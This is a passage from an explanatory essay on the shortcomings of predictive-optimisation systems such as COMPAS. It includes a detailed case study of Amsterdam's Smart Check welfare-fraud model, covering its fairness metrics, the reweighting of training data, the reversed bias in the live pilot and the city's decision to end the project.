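| The recorded outcome isn't the one that matters | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The training records don't match the people being judged | A child maltreatment model in Pennsylvania lacks data on families who pay for private care |
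| People's lives are hard to predict | A model with two facts about a defendant does nearly as well as COMPAS with 137 |
| The system performs differently for different groups | COMPAS's unequal error rates |
| People can't contest the result | A glitch gave families wrong maltreatment scores, and they had no way of knowing |
| People change their behaviour to suit the test | Applicants fill their résumés with words from the job advertisement |

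Wang and colleagues found some evidence for each of the seven shortcomings in each of the eight systems, but the evidence was concrete for only 22 of the 56 combinations. For the other 34, they relied on their own analysis or on research about a similar product. COMPAS, which researchers have studied heavily, has concrete evidence for six of the seven shortcomings, and the life insurance tool has none. Wang and colleagues blame the gaps on secretive companies and a lack of research, and say that the gaps don't make the case weak. The case is still uneven, because it is strong for COMPAS and the child maltreatment tool but closer to a well-founded suspicion for several of the others.

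The team drew its list of shortcomings from past controversies, which may not be representative because newspapers write about algorithms more often when something has gone wrong. Their better argument is that each shortcoming comes from a step every developer has to take, such as choosing an outcome to predict or finding records to learn from. If that's right, a new product will probably have the same shortcomings even if it never makes the news.

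### What a repair would cost

Wang and colleagues explain how developers could fix some of these problems. A court could run an experiment to see which defendants benefit from supervision, rather than predict who will be arrested. A lender could give every rejected applicant an explanation and a person to appeal to. Officials could ask the people affected to help decide what fairness should mean. Each fix removes something that made the product attractive. Experiments need local data and take years, so the vendor can no longer sell the same model everywhere. Explanations, appeals and public meetings need staff, which reduces the savings.

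Two of the shortcomings may be impossible to fix. Some crimes are impulsive, and no amount of data will predict them. When groups have different base rates, adjusting the model moves the unfairness from one metric to another without addressing the causes of the difference. Wang and colleagues would instead look to remedies such as reminding defendants of their court dates, which research has found reduces missed appearances.

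This argument is partly true by definition. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each repair moves a system away from what they mean by predictive optimisation, so a thoroughly repaired system is no longer a counterexample to their argument. A hospital or court would care more about whether the repaired system worked well than whether it still fit that definition. A tool that saved less money than its maker promised could still be better than what it replaced.

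Jon Kleinberg and other researchers are more optimistic, arguing that some decisions need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, and carrying one won't change the weather. Their main practical example was joint replacement, which is wasted on patients who die within months. They calculated that withholding it from the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations. Wang and colleagues reply that the policy would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, so nearly four out of five of its refusals would be mistakes. The model also assumes that everyone at the same risk of dying would gain equally from a new hip. A hospital with too few surgeons might still accept that error rate, but its decision would hardly depend on prediction alone.

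Accuracy claims can mislead much as fairness claims can. The creators of the child maltreatment tool compared its accuracy to that of a mammogram. They later found that their early estimates had been too optimistic, because information the model shouldn't have had had leaked into the test. The mammogram comparison relied directly on medicine's reputation, which makes it a clearer appeal to scientific authority than most fairness metrics are.

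Wang and colleagues conclude that systems of this kind should be presumed illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, and offer 27 questions for them to answer. Higher stakes call for a stronger justification, so pretrial detention needs a stronger one than hiring. A defendant faces a single court, while a job applicant rejected by one firm can usually try another. That difference would shrink if most employers in an industry bought the same test.

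They also suggest alternatives. A university could at least admit how little anyone can predict by holding a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. They think a lottery may be unsuitable for bail, where people expect like cases to be treated alike. Governments can also use simple categories that people can understand and argue about. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities put health workers near the front of the queue, partly because they were at high risk and partly because people felt they had earned it. A model that ranked everyone by risk of death could not have taken the second reason into account.

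Campaigners now usually have to prove that a system does harm, often without access to its data. Under Wang and colleagues' proposal, a county that wanted a risk score would first have to show that the score did more good than an alternative such as phoning defendants the day before their hearings.

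## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and compared it with the city's own caseworkers before deciding whether to keep it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and documents as soon as they asked. European privacy law prevented it from sharing individual results, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

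Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to help identify benefits fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the child care benefits system. Most of them were migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), the investigation's main article, quotes Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who hoped to "show the people in Amsterdam we do good and we do fair".

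### What the model predicted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the file to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and visit the applicant's home unannounced. According to Bodaar's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of the investigations would find errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

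The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. A score above 0.56 marked the application as "investigation-worthy". An enforcement employee would then check whether the application needed investigating, and another employee would make the final decision on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms.

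The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those files were labeled "investigation-worthy," although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The label did not mean that a person had committed fraud, and the city admitted that its staff had applied it subjectively. The files also covered only people whom someone had already decided to investigate, so any prejudice in those decisions could have carried over into the model.

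### The city's fairness metric

Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They chose a metric called the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse Reports calculated it for the first version of the model, along with three alternatives:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
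| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the metrics in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants by the metric in the last. The city rejected the last metric because it thought it focused too narrowly on efficiency.

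The city's choice was reasonable but has a weakness. If $p$ is the share of a group whose applications need investigating, and $FPR$ is the false positive rate in the third row, then

$$\text{false positive share} = (1-p) \times FPR$$

A group with a high $p$ has fewer people whom the model can wrongly flag. The figures in the table imply that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, the two groups would have been equal on its metric. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

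### Correcting the first version

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

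The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which governments rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite tendencies, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women more often than men.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Suppose there are 100 files from each nationality group, and 40 of the Western files and 60 of the non-Western files are labelled "investigation-worthy". If each of those 40 counts as 1.25 files and each of those 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of about 50 labelled files. The team would then give the remaining Western files less weight and the remaining non-Western files more, so that each group still totals 100. These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

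After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct the other differences, and the bias against men remained. The share of flags that were wrong now differed much more between nationality groups, as one would expect from the proofs about conflicting metrics. The model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than people without children, and that gap widened too. The city did not notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

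Internal tests suggested that the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The good fairness score therefore helped the project go ahead, as the authority claim predicts, though it mainly persuaded people who were already working on the project. The city also told the public in its Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The register still listed this advantage in September 2025, two years after the city had stopped using the model.

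### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check, this time with real consequences. The groups that the model wrongly flagged more often were now different:

| | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Men |
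| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cutoff that was too low, which is unsurprising when more than half of the training files had the label. Raising the cutoff could have fixed that, but the journalists found no such simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

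The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than it sounds. The main article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to the methodology, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the methodology is right, the caseworkers' results came from an earlier period and may cover different applicants.

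The city gives a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it gives no figures. The journalists published their figures, so their account is easier to check, though their data came from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

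The two accounts of bias may conflict less than they seem to, because officials could reasonably have seen an apparent bias and still been unsure whether it was real. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people, chance would be much less likely to produce the same 22% gap.

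### Why the city stopped

The city had required certainty that it could prevent unintended discrimination. De Koning conceded that the team could not "definitely" rule it out, but wanted about 12 more months for testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city council backed the decision the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

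Certainty that there will be no discrimination is a very high standard, and Amsterdam's caseworkers would not have met it either. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because people can only establish it once it has happened.

### What welfare recipients objected to

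The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. City staff first presented the model to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections, which a better metric could have answered to different degrees.

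The Council objected that it was discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. In response, the city removed age and reduced the number of variables. A fairness metric can show whether the model still disadvantages older or younger people indirectly. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The city could have tested those groups too, but with only 1,600 applications, the smallest would have had too few people for a reliable result.

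The Council's second objection was that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city would score every applicant to find that 3%. A more accurate model would have led to fewer investigations of innocent people, but equalising its mistakes between groups would not have changed how many people it scored. The city could have replied that caseworkers already looked at every application, so the dispute was about how much more intrusive it is to score people by their resemblance to past cases.

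The third objection was that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. No metric could resolve this. Publishing the model in the register helped with transparency, but the elected city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

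De Koning doubted that anything would have won over the Participation Council, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Some research suggests that its members would have been hard to persuade. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI, and they still fundamentally rejected it. But the Council's members had also asked a practical question, whether the model was to their "advantage or disadvantage", and the pilot gave them little reason to think it was to their advantage.

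### The bias the city went back to

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues instead that by ending the pilot, the city chose to return to a process that its own analysis had found biased. The caseworkers tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, the same groups the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, and notes that nobody tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

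Amsterdam's experience is a strong argument for measuring fairness. Rotterdam never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam ran the tests, and the results gave an alderman a reason to stop the project after years of work. The city might not have discovered its caseworkers' bias if it had never tried to build a fair model.

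The measurement of human bias was limited, though, because an applicant counted as wrongly flagged only if a city employee later decided the application had not needed investigating. If those employees were harsher towards one group, some of that group's wrongful flags would have counted as correct, and both the model and the caseworkers would have looked fairer to that group than they were.

After the pilot, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by 2025 it had postponed the report several times. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city government wrote that it could not prevent bias because every person has some. It added that a second employee checks every decision on an application.

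The letter also announced a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Random checks could reveal much more than the existing records, because they would show how common errors are in each group, and the city could compare those rates with how often its caseworkers choose to investigate each group.

Complaints are a poor substitute, because someone who is needlessly investigated usually can't tell whether a person of another nationality with the same file would have avoided it. The letter reports 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, but only four since 2020 whose recorded subject included the word "discrimination".

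### What the city did next

When the journalists asked Bodaar in 2025 about using AI to assess welfare applicants again, Bodaar replied, "Niente, zero, nada." The city did not give up algorithms in general. Shortly before the pilot ended, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) wrote that doing without them altogether was neither possible nor desirable. Since July 2025, the city has used an algorithm, described in Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, to identify which tax relief requests from low-income residents qualify for approval.

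De Zwart had suggested going further and building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Another Algorithm Register entry describes a similar system, in which government records are matched to find people who may qualify for low-income support, and those whose eligibility is uncertain are sent a letter. If such a system selects someone wrongly, that person gets an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

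In July 2024 the city also added the word "deliberate" to its policy on people who fail to report information that affects their benefits, as Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024) records. According to the draft letter, it planned to reduce fines and shorten the repayment period for welfare debts that people had run up unintentionally.

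The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). A year later it set up a smaller successor, whose advice the city executive must expressly consider but need not follow, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). Neither decision mentions Smart Check.

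### Did Smart Check displace anything?

IJmker and a colleague on the city council thought the money spent on the model could have paid for more staff to make personal contact with residents. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. The money and the staff hours spent on reweighting could have gone to other work, but none of the three described a plan that the city dropped or postponed for the model.

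The new enforcement rules came after the pilot, but this is weak evidence that Smart Check had been delaying them, because the city could have been working on both at once. A city spokesperson told the journalists that its welfare policy had emphasised trust for years, but that national law obliges municipalities to punish people. If so, the city could not have provided some of the gentler treatment that advocates wanted, whether or not it used an algorithm.

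The project may have displaced a narrower fix. Once the city knew that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often, it could have retrained them or changed their instructions. It worked on correcting the model instead, perhaps because it expected the model to replace the caseworkers' screening anyway. An internal memo giving that reason for leaving the caseworkers' process alone would be good evidence that the project displaced the fix, but neither the journalists nor the city cites one.
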